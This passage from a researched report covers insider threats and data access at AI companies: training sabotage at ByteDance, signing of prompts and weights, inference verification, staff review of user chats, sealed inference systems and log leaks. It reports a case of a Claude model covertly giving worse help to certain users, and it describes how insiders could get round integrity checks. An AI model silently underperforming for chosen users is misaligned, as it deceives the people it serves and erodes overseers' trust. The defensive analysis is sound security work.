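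Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) compared eight AI companies and found that only Anthropic and xAI published prompts for their leading systems. Anthropic's published prompts cover its website and mobile apps but not the service that other companies build on, and Willison found that they left out the descriptions of the model's tools. The European Union's code of practice asks companies that sign it to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but the reported prompt can be out of date within a day.

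### Interference with training at ByteDance

A company can undo a bad prompt in seconds, but damage to a training run can go unnoticed for weeks. Training often fails without any tampering, and the only sign of damage may be a model that learns badly.

In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously" interfering with model training. It said the intern had worked on its commercial technology team and had not affected its large models, its online business or any commercial project. In an internal notice in November, ByteDance said he had tampered with code because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*.

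Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the interference had involved more than 8,000 GPUs and caused losses of $10 million or more, and that the intern had sat through meetings about the faults "pretending to be clueless". ByteDance called the figures "seriously exaggerated" (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*) but gave none of its own.

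The rumoured figures are at least consistent with each other. At $2 per GPU-hour, 8,000 GPUs would cost $10 million in 26 days. Former colleagues say the first affected project used at most 100 GPUs, so even two months of entirely wasted computing would cost less than $300,000.

The intern, Tian Keyu, gave his account on a podcast in October 2026, after founding an AI company that investors had valued at $200 million. He admitted stopping or stalling a fellow intern's jobs with a program that GPT had written for him, but said he had never been short of GPUs. He said he was angry because that intern had been stopping other people's programs and the team's leader had done nothing. Former colleagues then circulated a document that contradicts him. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) compares the two accounts, which differ widely on how long the interference lasted and what it affected.

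| Account | Duration | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | June and July 2024 | One research project |
| Tian Keyu | About five times in roughly ten days | One intern's jobs |
| Former colleagues | Four months | A research project and a larger video-generation project |

ByteDance's dates come from TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). Three people signed the colleagues' document, and 凤凰网 found that two of them were joint first authors on the Goku video project. They were in a position to know, though they also have a grievance. ByteDance and Tian both have an interest in making the damage look limited.

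ByteDance sued Tian for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the larger claim and the demand for a public apology. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in mid-October 2026. 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, quotes Tian as accepting the payment and saying that he had never claimed to have done nothing wrong. In 2024, an unnamed source inside ByteDance had told a Chinese newspaper that Tian repeatedly denied wrongdoing.

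Accounts of the case differ. Tian's colleagues say that on 30 July 2024, while looking into another failed job, they found strange changes in the code that loads training data on one machine. The machine's login record showed that only its owner and Tian had used it. The next day they found more suspicious code in Tian's personal folder, some of which affected how training combined its results. By then, they say, the team had spent months rerunning jobs and suspecting the hardware, and Tian had taken part in the meetings about the faults.

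Reviewing the team's shared code would not have found this, because the altered file was a copy on one machine. A company can find such changes by computing a hash of each file before a job starts. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents, and changing even one letter gives a different hash. If the data loader's hash doesn't match the approved version's, the job should not start. The check takes seconds, but an administrator who can alter the checking program can defeat it, so the program should run from a machine that researchers can't change.

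Another Chinese case shows that staff can destroy training data if their old access still works. A Beijing company moved its short-drama department's AI work to a new cluster and told staff they were no longer allowed to use the old one. They all acknowledged the message, but the company left at least one old login working. On 3 September 2024 an engineer surnamed Wang used his, failed to find his own department's folder, and entered a command to delete everything in the AI games department's folder. He then went home, and the command ran for more than 17 hours and affected about 89 terabytes of models and training data, according to 新浪网's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026).

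If the deletion ran at a steady pace, it removed more than five terabytes an hour, and an alert set at one terabyte would have sounded within 12 minutes. Requiring a second person to approve large deletions would have prevented the loss. 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026), citing China's top prosecution office, reports that Wang was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison and had to pay more than 204,000 yuan. According to the headline of 新浪网's *程序员为干私活，恶意删除公司海量AI核心数据，被判五年十个月* (2026), he wanted to do private work. If so, personal use of a cluster ended in serious damage.

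### Checking which model is answering

Tian's former colleagues also allege that when he invited colleagues to try his team's new image model, they were actually using PixArt, a model that anyone can download. They say he had the software add the word "City" to every input so that colleagues wouldn't notice by giving both models the same request. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations when 凤凰网 published its article. Whether or not the allegation is true, people who see only a model's output can't easily tell which model produced it.

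Digital signatures solve part of this problem. When reviewers approve a prompt or a set of weights, the company signs its hash with a secret key. Each server checks the signature before it loads the file and refuses anything unsigned or altered. This works only if the server actually performs the check, so companies are also developing hardware that can prove what software a server is running. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design in which only servers that pass this hardware check can read users' data.

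A signature on a file can't show that the answer a user receives came from that file. Someone might load the approved weights but send users' requests to another model, or alter the answer before it reaches the user. Inference verification checks the output. In principle, a separate computer with the approved weights can repeat a sample of the work and compare the results. Small differences between chips make it hard to require an exact match, and repeating even 1% of answers adds about 1% to the cost of running the model.

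Anthropic announced on 19 October 2026 that it had built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. The update, in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, does not explain the method. While developing the prototype, the company also began signing all its internal token traffic, the pieces of text that pass between its systems, so that the receiving system can detect any alteration. The signing has caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". This is encouraging evidence that signing can reveal a rare fault in a very large flow of data, but it does not show that signing would stop a skilled insider, who would try to change the text before it was signed.

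Anthropic originally called the project "provable inference" and changed the name because it now thinks several methods could give high assurance. The old name was also too strong for a check on weights, which would not detect a change to the prompt. When Grok's prompt was edited on 14 May 2025, its weights could still have been exactly the approved ones.

A company can also deliberately alter answers while using the approved weights. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Fable model would silently give worse help to people it detected developing frontier language models. The methods included changing the prompt. After public anger, Anthropic switched to visibly passing such requests to an older model. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues from this case that companies should pledge not to make hidden changes like these, and should publish standards for the whole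 system, not just the model. A pledge is weak protection, as Forethought concedes, but it would give employees a clear breach to report.

To cover edits like xAI's, the company must sign the complete prompt as well as the weights, and record which versions of both produced each answer. A server that rejected unsigned prompts would have blocked the 3:15 a.m. change unless the person making it could also use the signing key. That key therefore needs stricter protection than the prompt had, and no employee should be able to use it alone.

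## Limiting staff access to users' conversations

A company that records which prompt and weights produced each answer will often also keep the answer and what the user wrote. Some staff need to read these conversations, and the company has to give them access without giving it to everyone else.

### Why staff need to read conversations

Abuse is the strongest reason to let staff read users' conversations. Software that scans chats for misuse makes mistakes, so a person should review the chat before the company bans an account or calls the police. OpenAI has said that when a user seems to be planning to harm others, it sends the chats to a small team that can ban accounts. The company may tell the police if a reviewer finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time, out of respect for privacy, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT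 Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*.

Companies also read chats to check whether the answers are good, but a small sample is enough for that. If a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, a random sample of 5,000, or one in 2,000, is enough to estimate the share of bad answers to within about 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. Support staff usually need only the conversation a customer is complaining about, which the customer can share with them.

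Legal demands are the least predictable reason for keeping chats. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York handling news publishers' copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. The obligation lasted until late September. A company that promises to delete chats within 30 days can therefore do so only if no court orders otherwise.

None of this work requires standing access to every chat. If software flags one in 10,000 of those 10 million conversations, reviewers have 1,000 to read each day. At three minutes each, that takes 50 hours, a full day's work for about seven people.

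### What five companies promise

OpenAI lists four reasons for which authorised staff and outside service providers may read ChatGPT conversations, and says it logs all access. By contrast, Anthropic's employees cannot read a consumer's chats by default. The exceptions are chats the user has agreed to share when giving feedback, and chats that designated members of its Trust & Safety team need in order to enforce its rules.

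Another Anthropic help page, *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, describes a third exception that the first page omits. If users let Anthropic train on their chats, a small number of people involved in training may have access to them, after software has removed the link to the user's ID. Accounts differ on how users give that permission. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) describes the training as on unless the user opts out, while *Claude privacy*, a blog post by Anonyome, a company that sells privacy tools, calls it opt-in.

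Google sets out its rules in the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, where much depends on a setting called Keep Activity. Meta's most detailed description of human review (Meta, 2025) covers only voice conversations on its Quest headsets. xAI (2025) gives the rules for Grok's own app and website in a short list of questions and answers. The last column of the table refers only to these documents, and a company may provide some of the missing details elsewhere.

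| Company | Who may read chats | After which trigger | How long the company keeps them | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A limited number of staff and service providers | Abuse or a security incident; support or troubleshooting; legal matters; model improvement, unless the user opts out | Up to 30 days after deletion; longer for security or legal reasons | How much longer |
| Anthropic | Designated Trust & Safety staff; a few people involved in training | Enforcement of its rules; feedback; permission to train | Anonyome gives about 30 days, up to five years with permission to train, and up to two years for flagged chats | Whether contractors read chats; what happens after a legal demand |
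| Google | Reviewers, including those at service providers | Quality review if Keep Activity is on; safety review either way; feedback | 18 months by default; 72 hours with Keep Activity off; up to three years once a reviewer has read them | How long it keeps a chat that it reviews for safety with Keep Activity off |
| Meta (Quest only) | Vetted and trained reviewers | Product improvement; audio only if the user allows storage | Up to one year | Whether turning off audio storage also stops people reading the transcripts |
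| xAI | A limited number of authorised personnel | "Specific business purposes", including model improvement, misuse and legal duties | Up to 30 days after deletion, with exceptions | What the other purposes are; whether "personnel" includes contractors |

None of the five gives the number of people with access or the share of chats they read. None promises to tell users when someone has read their conversation, so users have little chance of discovering misuse or complaining about it.

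Deleting a chat may not delete every copy. If a Google reviewer has read the chat, Google keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years, even after the user clears their history. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* lets the company keep content from a banned account to protect its services and sets no end date. The policy also lets OpenAI share a user's information with authorities if it decides in its "sole discretion" that the user broke its terms or the law. Under the same policy, an employer's administrators can read chats in the accounts they manage.

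Business customers usually get stricter terms, but these can be unclear too. xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXSI in its terms for businesses, may let staff review business data "when legally required, such as investigating security incidents and potential misuse". Companies often investigate misuse without any legal duty to do so, so it is unclear how far the exception extends. SpaceXSI's *Enterprise FAQs* are dated February 2025, before the company adopted that name, so the date can't be used to trace changes.

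Companies can also withdraw an assurance. Facebook removed a statement that it would not share identifying information from AI chats, such as usernames, with third parties, according to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. The removal doesn't prove that Meta started sharing this information, but users can no longer hold the company to the statement. The Stanford researchers, who compared 28 documents from six American companies, found that privacy policies generally lacked essential information about what developers do.

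### What happened where access was loose

Ring, a home camera maker that Amazon bought in 2018, once let every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine open any customer's videos. According to a 2023 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women between June and August 2017. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom".

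A female colleague noticed and reported him. Her supervisor replied that it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts, and took the report further only after realising that the man was choosing videos of "pretty girls". Ring then dismissed him. Ring had no system for spotting improper viewing, so it caught him only by luck. The FTC alleged that, for the same reason, Ring could not know how many other employees had done something similar.

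Ring denied breaking the law but agreed to a settlement. It had to pay $5.8 million for refunds, limit and control human review of videos, and submit to regular outside assessments of its privacy and security programme. It also had to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. A similar deletion requirement could cost an AI company far more than the payment, because deleting a model trained on users' conversations might destroy months of work.

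The Tesla employees who misused customers' images needed to see them for their work, which was labelling pictures from car cameras to train the company's driving software. Reuters reported in April 2023 that between 2019 and 2022 groups of employees had shared some of these images on Tesla's internal messaging system, including a video of a naked man approaching a car. Tesla had told customers that recordings were anonymous, but seven former employees said their software could show where a recording was made, which might reveal where an owner lived.

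Reuters relied on former employees and could not obtain the images. Some of the people it interviewed had seen no improper sharing. If the account is right, many colleagues knew about the sharing and did not stop it. Narrower access would not have solved the problem, because the labellers needed the pictures. A labelling tool that blocked copying would have made sharing harder, though labellers could still have photographed their screens. A Tesla owner sued the company within days, but no regulator is known to have issued an order like Ring's.

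The reviewers of Meta's AI chats appear to have broken no rules. In 2025, Business Insider spoke to four contract workers, hired through the outside platforms Alignerr and Outlier, who rated conversations with Meta's AI. They had seen users' names, phone numbers, e-mail addresses, selfies and explicit photos, and thought such details were more common in Meta's projects than in other clients'. Meta replied that it deliberately limits what contractors see but permits some to use personal information on projects that tailor the AI to individuals (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*).

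Checks for improper viewing would have found nothing here, since the contractors were opening what Meta had assigned to them. The public learned about the practice only because the contractors talked to a reporter. People who listened to recordings for Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, both of which Smith mentions, gave similar accounts earlier, so the practice is not new or unique to Meta.

In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers reported that workers in Kenya were reviewing footage from Meta's camera glasses. They worked for Sama, an outsourcing company, and labelled the footage to train Meta's AI. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one told the newspapers, as quoted by Fortune (2026). Wearers had filmed bank details and people undressing and using the toilet.

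According to Board Stewardship's *Meta Faces UK ICO’s Scrutiny After Reports Of Smart Glasses Content Review*, Meta said that it filters the footage from its smart glasses, for example by blurring faces, and that its terms of service mention manual review. A lawsuit filed in California in March alleges that some workers nevertheless saw identifiable faces. On 31 August the plaintiffs extended the suit to people whom wearers had filmed without their knowledge. Those people never accepted Meta's terms, so a clause about manual review can hardly count as their consent. Hong (2026) reports in *‘Feeding the beast’* that Meta disputes the allegations.

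Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the newspapers published their investigation, and on 16 April Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*. Whatever Meta's reason, other reviewers may conclude that they could lose their jobs for talking about what they see. That is a serious problem because such practices have come to light mainly through conversations with reporters.

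Regulators in Britain and Kenya opened inquiries, and two Democratic senators began their own on 29 October, according to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*. Dent (2026) reports in *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses* that the senators asked Meta how it is reducing the risks. These investigations and requests for information may or may not lead to orders.

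### Opening one case at a time

A company can replace general access with access to one conversation at a time. Suppose software flags a chat as a possible request for help with stalking. The system opens a case and assigns it to a reviewer, who can read only that conversation. She sees a random case number instead of the account name, and software has replaced names, phone numbers and addresses in the text with labels such as "Person A".

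She concludes that the user is writing a novel and closes the case, which ends her access. If she had needed earlier chats to decide, she would have requested them and given a reason. If she had found a real threat, she would have needed the user's identity, and a second reviewer would have had to approve revealing it. If 5% of 1,000 daily cases need a second reviewer's approval and each approval takes two minutes, the second reviewers spend 100 minutes a day on them.

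Under such a system, the Ring employee would have needed at least 81 cases, each based on a complaint or a flag. He could have invented complaints, but 81 false ones from women who had never contacted Ring would have been much easier to discover than his viewing of videos he was already free to open.

Masking is the weaker part of this design. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before it sends them to service providers, but users often identify themselves in what they write. In the 2025 case, a journalist found a user's Facebook profile within minutes from one sexually explicit chat, according to The Hans India's *Meta Contractors Accessed Private AI Chats Containing Personal Data*. Meta changes the pitch of Quest recordings before people review them, which disguises the voice but leaves spoken names audible.

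Even good masking software misses some identifying details. If it hides 99% of them and a typical chat contains five, at least one will remain in 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, of chats. A team that reads 1,000 chats a day would see about 49 such chats. The company therefore still has to limit who can review chats and stop reviewers from copying what they read.

### Studying use through summaries

Many employees want to know what people generally use a chatbot for and don't need to read individual chats. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this purpose. A model writes a short description of each conversation without personal details. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model then gives each group a title and a summary. The system discards groups that come from too few users or conversations, and staff see only what is left, such as the number of people who asked for help with a job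 application.

In Anthropic's own test on invented conversations, Clio recovered the mix of topics with about 94% accuracy. This is good evidence that the summaries are useful, but privacy depends on other things, including whether the model leaves out identifying details and the minimum group size the company sets. A minimum of 50 users would hide a support group of 30 patients but not 60 employees of one firm who asked about the same unannounced merger, so the summary would also have to omit the firm's name.

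Staff can't use summaries to resolve an individual complaint or tell whether one user is dangerous. Anthropic therefore runs a second version of Clio for safety work, whose results staff can link back to accounts, and limits those results to a small number of authorised people. Users' privacy then depends on access controls again, and the company needs something like the case system to decide when anyone may open the chats behind a worrying group.

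### Systems their operators cannot read

Case approval and summaries protect users only if the company follows its own rules, since an administrator could change the software and read the chats. Apple tried to remove that possibility with Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in June 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop.

1. The phone asks Apple's servers to prove which software they are running. Each server answers with a statement signed by a key built into its hardware.
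2. The phone checks the statement against a public list of approved software. Apple can add to the list but can't alter earlier entries without leaving evidence.
3. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that pass this check can decrypt it. It sends the request through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address from Apple.
4. The server runs the model, returns the answer and discards the request. Administrators have no way to log in to the server remotely, and the only records that can leave it are of kinds Apple has specified in advance.

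An Apple engineer who wanted to read requests would have to write new software and add it to the public list, where outsiders could examine it. Apple publishes the software, along with the source code of some parts, and offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. Researchers can therefore check much more than they could if Apple had only made a written promise. However, the reward does not show that the system has passed an audit, and outsiders still have to trust that Apple built the hardware as described.

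Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models in a sealed part of Google's data centres for features such as summaries of recordings on Pixel phones. Google paid NCC Group, the consultancy that also reviewed Amazon's Nitro System, to examine the design between April and September 2025. NCC Group found that under certain conditions someone could work out who had sent a request from the timing of messages through the relay. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once. NCC Group also found three flaws in the software that checks the servers. An attacker could use these flaws to disrupt the service, among other things.

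NCC Group concluded overall that Google had strongly limited the risk of exposing users' data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". The design therefore protects well against a curious or corrupt employee, which was the danger in the Ring case, but less well against a decision by the company's leaders or an order they choose to obey.

Someone with physical access to the servers is also harder to stop. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that requires such access and uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from the sealed environments of recent Intel and AMD processors. The researchers did not attack Google's system, but part of it relies on AMD's technology, so the promise to users still depends partly on the security of the data centre.

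### Privacy and the ability to investigate

A company cannot investigate conversations that nobody can read. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* reports that OpenAI has used its monitoring to ban accounts whose users sought help with phishing and malware, including some tied to Russian criminal groups, and accounts associated with the Chinese government whose users sought designs for monitoring social media. If nobody had been able to read these conversations, OpenAI would not have had the text that showed what those users were doing. After its contractors' filters failed, Anthropic could search for harm only because it could still read their messages.

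Investigators also need to see how separate requests fit together. A criminal might ask for a polite e-mail in one chat, a copy of a bank's login page in another and a list of addresses in a third. A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record may pass all three. The case for keeping records is strongest for models that could help with a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon, because a single missed user might do great damage.

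Supporters of sealed systems can reply that almost everyone whose chats a company stores has done nothing wrong. A thief can steal any stored conversation, an employee can read it, and a court can demand it. The Ring case shows how long people with authorized access can go on misusing it. Monitoring also misses users who move to another service. BGR notes that some of the banned users wanted automation they could have got through DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor whose models anyone can download and run without supervision. Some people will ask an AI system about an illness or a violent partner only if they believe that no stranger will read the question.

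Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began retaining users' data from them for 30 days to support its safety work, even though it had agreed with several business customers to retain nothing. The article also reports that a researcher found Grok Build, xAI's coding assistant, uploading whole collections of customers' code. In one test, it sent 5.1 gigabytes, about 26,000 times the 192 kilobytes the task needed. Elon Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded.

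The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. xAI should never have collected the extra code through Grok Build, because it was of no use for the task, and Axios points out that customers have no clear way to verify that it was deleted. Anthropic has a plausible safety reason for keeping data for 30 days, but a business that signed up for zero retention has lost a protection it negotiated and must now rely on Anthropic's controls over who reads the data.

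Several partial remedies reduce the conflict. A company can run its misuse filter inside the sealed system, so that software reads every request and refuses dangerous ones without showing them to anyone. It can also release only flagged conversations, into storage that two people must open together. With 10 million conversations a day and one in 10,000 flagged, 30 days of storage would hold 30,000 conversations instead of 300 million. But if the filter catches 90% of serious misuse, there will be no text to examine when the police ask about the other 10%. Users would also have to trust the filter's settings, since a company that flagged everything would make every conversation readable by staff again.

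Users can report problems by sending a conversation to the company. This works well for harmful answers but badly for crimes, because criminals won't report their own chats. OpenAI offers qualifying business customers zero retention in its service for developers, and lets some customers control the keys that encrypt their stored data (*Business data privacy, security, and compliance*). A customer can use its key to cut off access to old conversations, but the model still has to process readable text while it answers.

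It makes sense to base the design on what the model can do. A phone feature that summarises recordings is of little use to a criminal and handles very private material, so the operator has little reason to be able to read that material. For a model that can find and exploit software flaws, it seems reasonable to keep records for 30 days and open them only case by case, provided that customers know about the records before they start typing.

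## What administrative work leaves behind and who finds it

When an engineer copies a user's conversation out of storage to investigate a fault, the controls on the stored conversation don't cover the copy. Most administrative work produces copies and records like these, and the people doing it often forget about them.

### One maintenance session

Suppose an engineer has to find out why a chatbot fails on some long conversations. She has an approved request and two hours of access, and she works from a dedicated machine. She logs in to a server and types about 40 commands, which the server saves in a history file. One command includes a database password, because typing it was quicker than fetching it from the credential store. She also signs in to a storage tool, which saves a token in a settings file.

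She then exports 300 failed conversations to a temporary folder and runs them through the chatbot's software. The software crashes repeatedly, and each time it writes the user's text to an error log. She pastes one of the errors into her team's chat channel with the user's question still in it. She also asks the company's internal AI assistant what a setting does, and pastes in the whole settings file. By 3:40 she has fixed the fault and logged out. That night, an automatic backup copies the server's files, including her export.

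The table gives typical durations, but each company sets its own.

| Trace | How long it tends to last | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Command history | Until newer commands replace it, often several hundred commands later | The engineer, the server's administrators and any program running under her account |
| Token in a settings file | From an hour to indefinitely, depending on the tool | The same people and programs |
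| Temporary copy | Days in a shared temporary folder; indefinitely in her own | Often everyone with an account on the server, unless she restricts it |
| Backup | Weeks to more than a year | Backup administrators and anyone who may restore files |
| Error log | Weeks or months | Most engineers who work on the service, and sometimes an outside supplier |
| Message to colleagues | Often years | Everyone in the channel, including people who join later |
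| Question to an AI assistant | As long as the employer chooses | Compliance staff and investigators |

The engineer broke at most one rule, by typing the password, but she still left behind 300 users' conversations and two credentials. Deleting the export promptly helps less than she might expect, because the nightly backups also contain it. If she deletes it after 14 days and the company keeps each backup for 30, the last copy disappears 44 days after she made the export.

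Private activity leaves traces in the same places as administrative work. If an administrator saved a medical letter on the server, the letter would be in the backup too, and she could not remove it herself. These traces differ from an audit log, which a company keeps on purpose and protects from the people whose activity it records.

### Two workstation backups at Microsoft

In July 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers exposed many of these traces when they published code and models for image recognition on GitHub. They included a link for downloading the models from Microsoft's cloud storage. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link opened the entire storage account, which held another 38 terabytes of private data. This included backups of two employees' workstations, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 Teams messages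 from 359 employees. The Stack reports that Wiz scanned only a small portion of the data and found credentials for Git, Teams, Azure, Docker and Slack.

The link was a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed web address that grants access to files in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Its creator chooses which files it opens, what visitors can do with them and when it expires. This one gave visitors full control. They could have deleted files or replaced the models with malicious versions, which other researchers would have downloaded believing they came from Microsoft.

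The link was originally due to expire on 5 October 2021, but on 6 October somebody extended it to 2051. The expiry date did little good because the link was easy to renew and nobody had to justify renewing it. Wiz found the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled it two days later, when it had been active for almost three years. Azure also offers a type of link that lasts at most seven days, which somebody would have had to renew about 150 times to keep access open for that long.

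Microsoft's security staff could hardly have found the link by looking through Azure. The creator's browser signs this type of link, so Azure has no record of it, and the storage account still looks private. Administrators can cancel the link only by replacing the key that signed it, which breaks every other link signed with that key. Wiz recommends keeping files meant for outsiders in a separate storage account, which would have protected the backups even if the researchers had made the same mistake with the link.

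Microsoft said the leak exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk, according to Fortune (2023). The first claim fits what Wiz found, but the second is harder to assess because the backups contained passwords to Microsoft services, and Microsoft would have needed to know whether anyone had used them. By default, Azure kept totals of storage activity for only 93 days, less than a tenth of the time the link was public. Unless the researchers had switched on more detailed logging, Microsoft would have had little evidence about earlier visitors.

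### DeepSeek's open log database

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz examined DeepSeek's publicly accessible systems and within minutes found a database that required no password. It held more than a million log entries dating from 6 January, including users' chats, secret keys and details of internal services in readable text. Anyone who found it could also have taken full control of it and perhaps gone further into DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it.

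A single request can produce several log entries, and some entries contain no chat, so a million log entries does not mean a million conversations. Wiz deliberately limited what it looked at, so it did not count the affected users. It also did not establish whether anyone else had found the database first, though anyone who looked could have found it as quickly as Wiz did.

A company that restricts who can open stored conversations can still expose the same text through its logs. The safest remedy is to remove users' text before the software writes the log entry, leaving the time, the error code and the length of the request. An engineer who needs the text can then request the conversation by giving a reason and getting approval. This slows repairs, particularly when a fault depends on the exact wording. For those cases, the company could log the text for one service for a day, in storage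 that only the engineers working on the fault can open.

### What workplace AI tools record about staff

The engineer's question to the AI assistant is a record about her as well as about the server. Microsoft says that each time an employee uses Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, the system automatically records who used it, when and where, and which files Copilot consulted. If a company already has auditing switched on, it doesn't need to set up anything else, and Microsoft keeps these records for 180 days by default.

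The text of questions and answers is also stored in a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox. The employer decides how long to keep it, according to Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses*. Closing the chat usually hides messages without removing them, and a legal or investigative hold on the mailbox suspends permanent deletion, according to an older version of Microsoft's guidance. Microsoft advises companies to use legal search tools to check what they have retained, because the messages visible in the app don't reliably show this.

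Microsoft (2024) introduced a screen that displayed staff questions and Copilot's answers but required a specific role to view them, so not every administrator could read them there. Investigators can filter Copilot activity by user and export it, according to *Copilot Retention, Auditing and eDiscovery* (Jay_Cotton, 2025), a summary of a Microsoft training session.

Staff who switch to another AI tool on a work computer may still leave a record. Microsoft says its auditing also covers other companies' AI applications when staff use them through a browser the employer manages. It says the auditing has no effect on users, so they would not notice it. Copilot's "memory" can also include details it has inferred from an employee's earlier chats, and Microsoft (2026) was developing a way for employers to retain old versions of these details for investigations.

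OpenAI documents similar records for business customers. Illingworth (2026), in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, quotes its statement that logs for its work product include "Work user prompts and agent responses". Illingworth points out that staff may accept that an employer can see which websites they visit without realising what this means for an AI tool, where they might type questions about their health, a job application or a grievance against their manager. If an employee asked Copilot about a symptom on 3 March, the audit record would be kept by default until 30 August, and investigators looking into an unrelated complaint in July might see it.

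At the end of September 2026, Illingworth knew of no employer shown to have disciplined someone for what they had typed into a company AI tool. The closest case he describes involved Teams messages at BT, the British telecoms company. After one report of misuse, BT reviewed three months of messages and dismissed two people for gross misconduct. Both won unfair dismissal claims, and the tribunal awarded them £26,396 and £31,553. The judge found that the managers had approached the matter with "a completely closed mind". AI prompts are a different kind of record, but an investigator can also misread them out of context.

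Companies have good reasons to keep records of staff chatbot use. An employee might paste a customer's secrets into a chatbot, and without a record the company couldn't find out what it had to tell the customer. But if staff think their manager might read every question, some will use private accounts for work questions, and the company has no control over the data there. It seems sensible to keep the record of who used the tool for 180 days and the text for perhaps 30, and to require a named case and a second person's approval before anyone reads the text. The company should tell staff about both periods before they use the tool.

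### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, US prosecutors cited questions to AI tools as evidence against an engineer at OpenAI. They allege that the engineer hid a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly intercepting conversations. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*), so no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

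The OpenAI engineer allegedly put some of the questions to an AI agent that the company provides for its staff. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports from court documents that, about six weeks before the alleged bugging, the engineer allegedly asked the agent which meeting rooms held six or more people, which would host high-powered meetings, and where external partners usually met. Authorities say the engineer also requested building addresses and senior leaders' calendars, according to Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (2026). According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, the engineer also allegedly searched for internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia, and about which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

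Prosecutors also cite requests from a chatbot account linked to the engineer's spouse. Between 24 and 30 September, someone using that account allegedly asked for help building an audio recorder, listening to it remotely and encrypting its memory card. Gioino reports that the account's user mentioned the engineer's chatbot account, and that the two accounts had identifiers and internet addresses in common. People who live together may share a connection and a computer, so the court may have to decide who made the requests. Prosecutors have not charged the spouse.

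OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September, about two days after it was allegedly installed. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes its contents as encrypted, but the FBI agent's affidavit, according to Gioino, says only that they "may have been" encrypted. OpenAI could not recover any files from the memory card, and it is not known whether the device captured a conversation. OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to trace the device to an employee, and had no sign that the employee had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data (ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026)).

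It is also unclear whether the questions to the internal agent gave OpenAI any warning. OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about this when Gioino's article appeared. A useful warning would have been hard to produce, because people who organise meetings often ask about rooms and calendars. If 5,000 employees each asked the agent ten questions a day and one in 1,000 was about a meeting room or an executive's calendar, investigators would have 50 questions to check every day, nearly all from people planning a meeting.

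Limiting what the agent can find would be more useful. The calendars and travel documents the engineer allegedly searched for were themselves records left by other people's work. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the conference room, yet an employee could apparently try to learn its purpose by asking the agent. An internal AI assistant should search only what the person asking has permission to open, and the company should review those permissions before connecting it.

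The prosecution has not charged the engineer with espionage. In October it said the engineer had often been in contact over WhatsApp with a member of the Saudi royal family, who according to AsiaOne tried to recruit them for a new AI venture. Contact with a possible employer could be an innocent explanation for some of the searches, or part of a motive. Constantin reports that at a hearing on 17 November, the judge was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should. Access to the full record matters in any case built on such queries, because an employee who has lost their account can't retrieve the other queries that might show what they were working on.

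### AI agents that read what staff left

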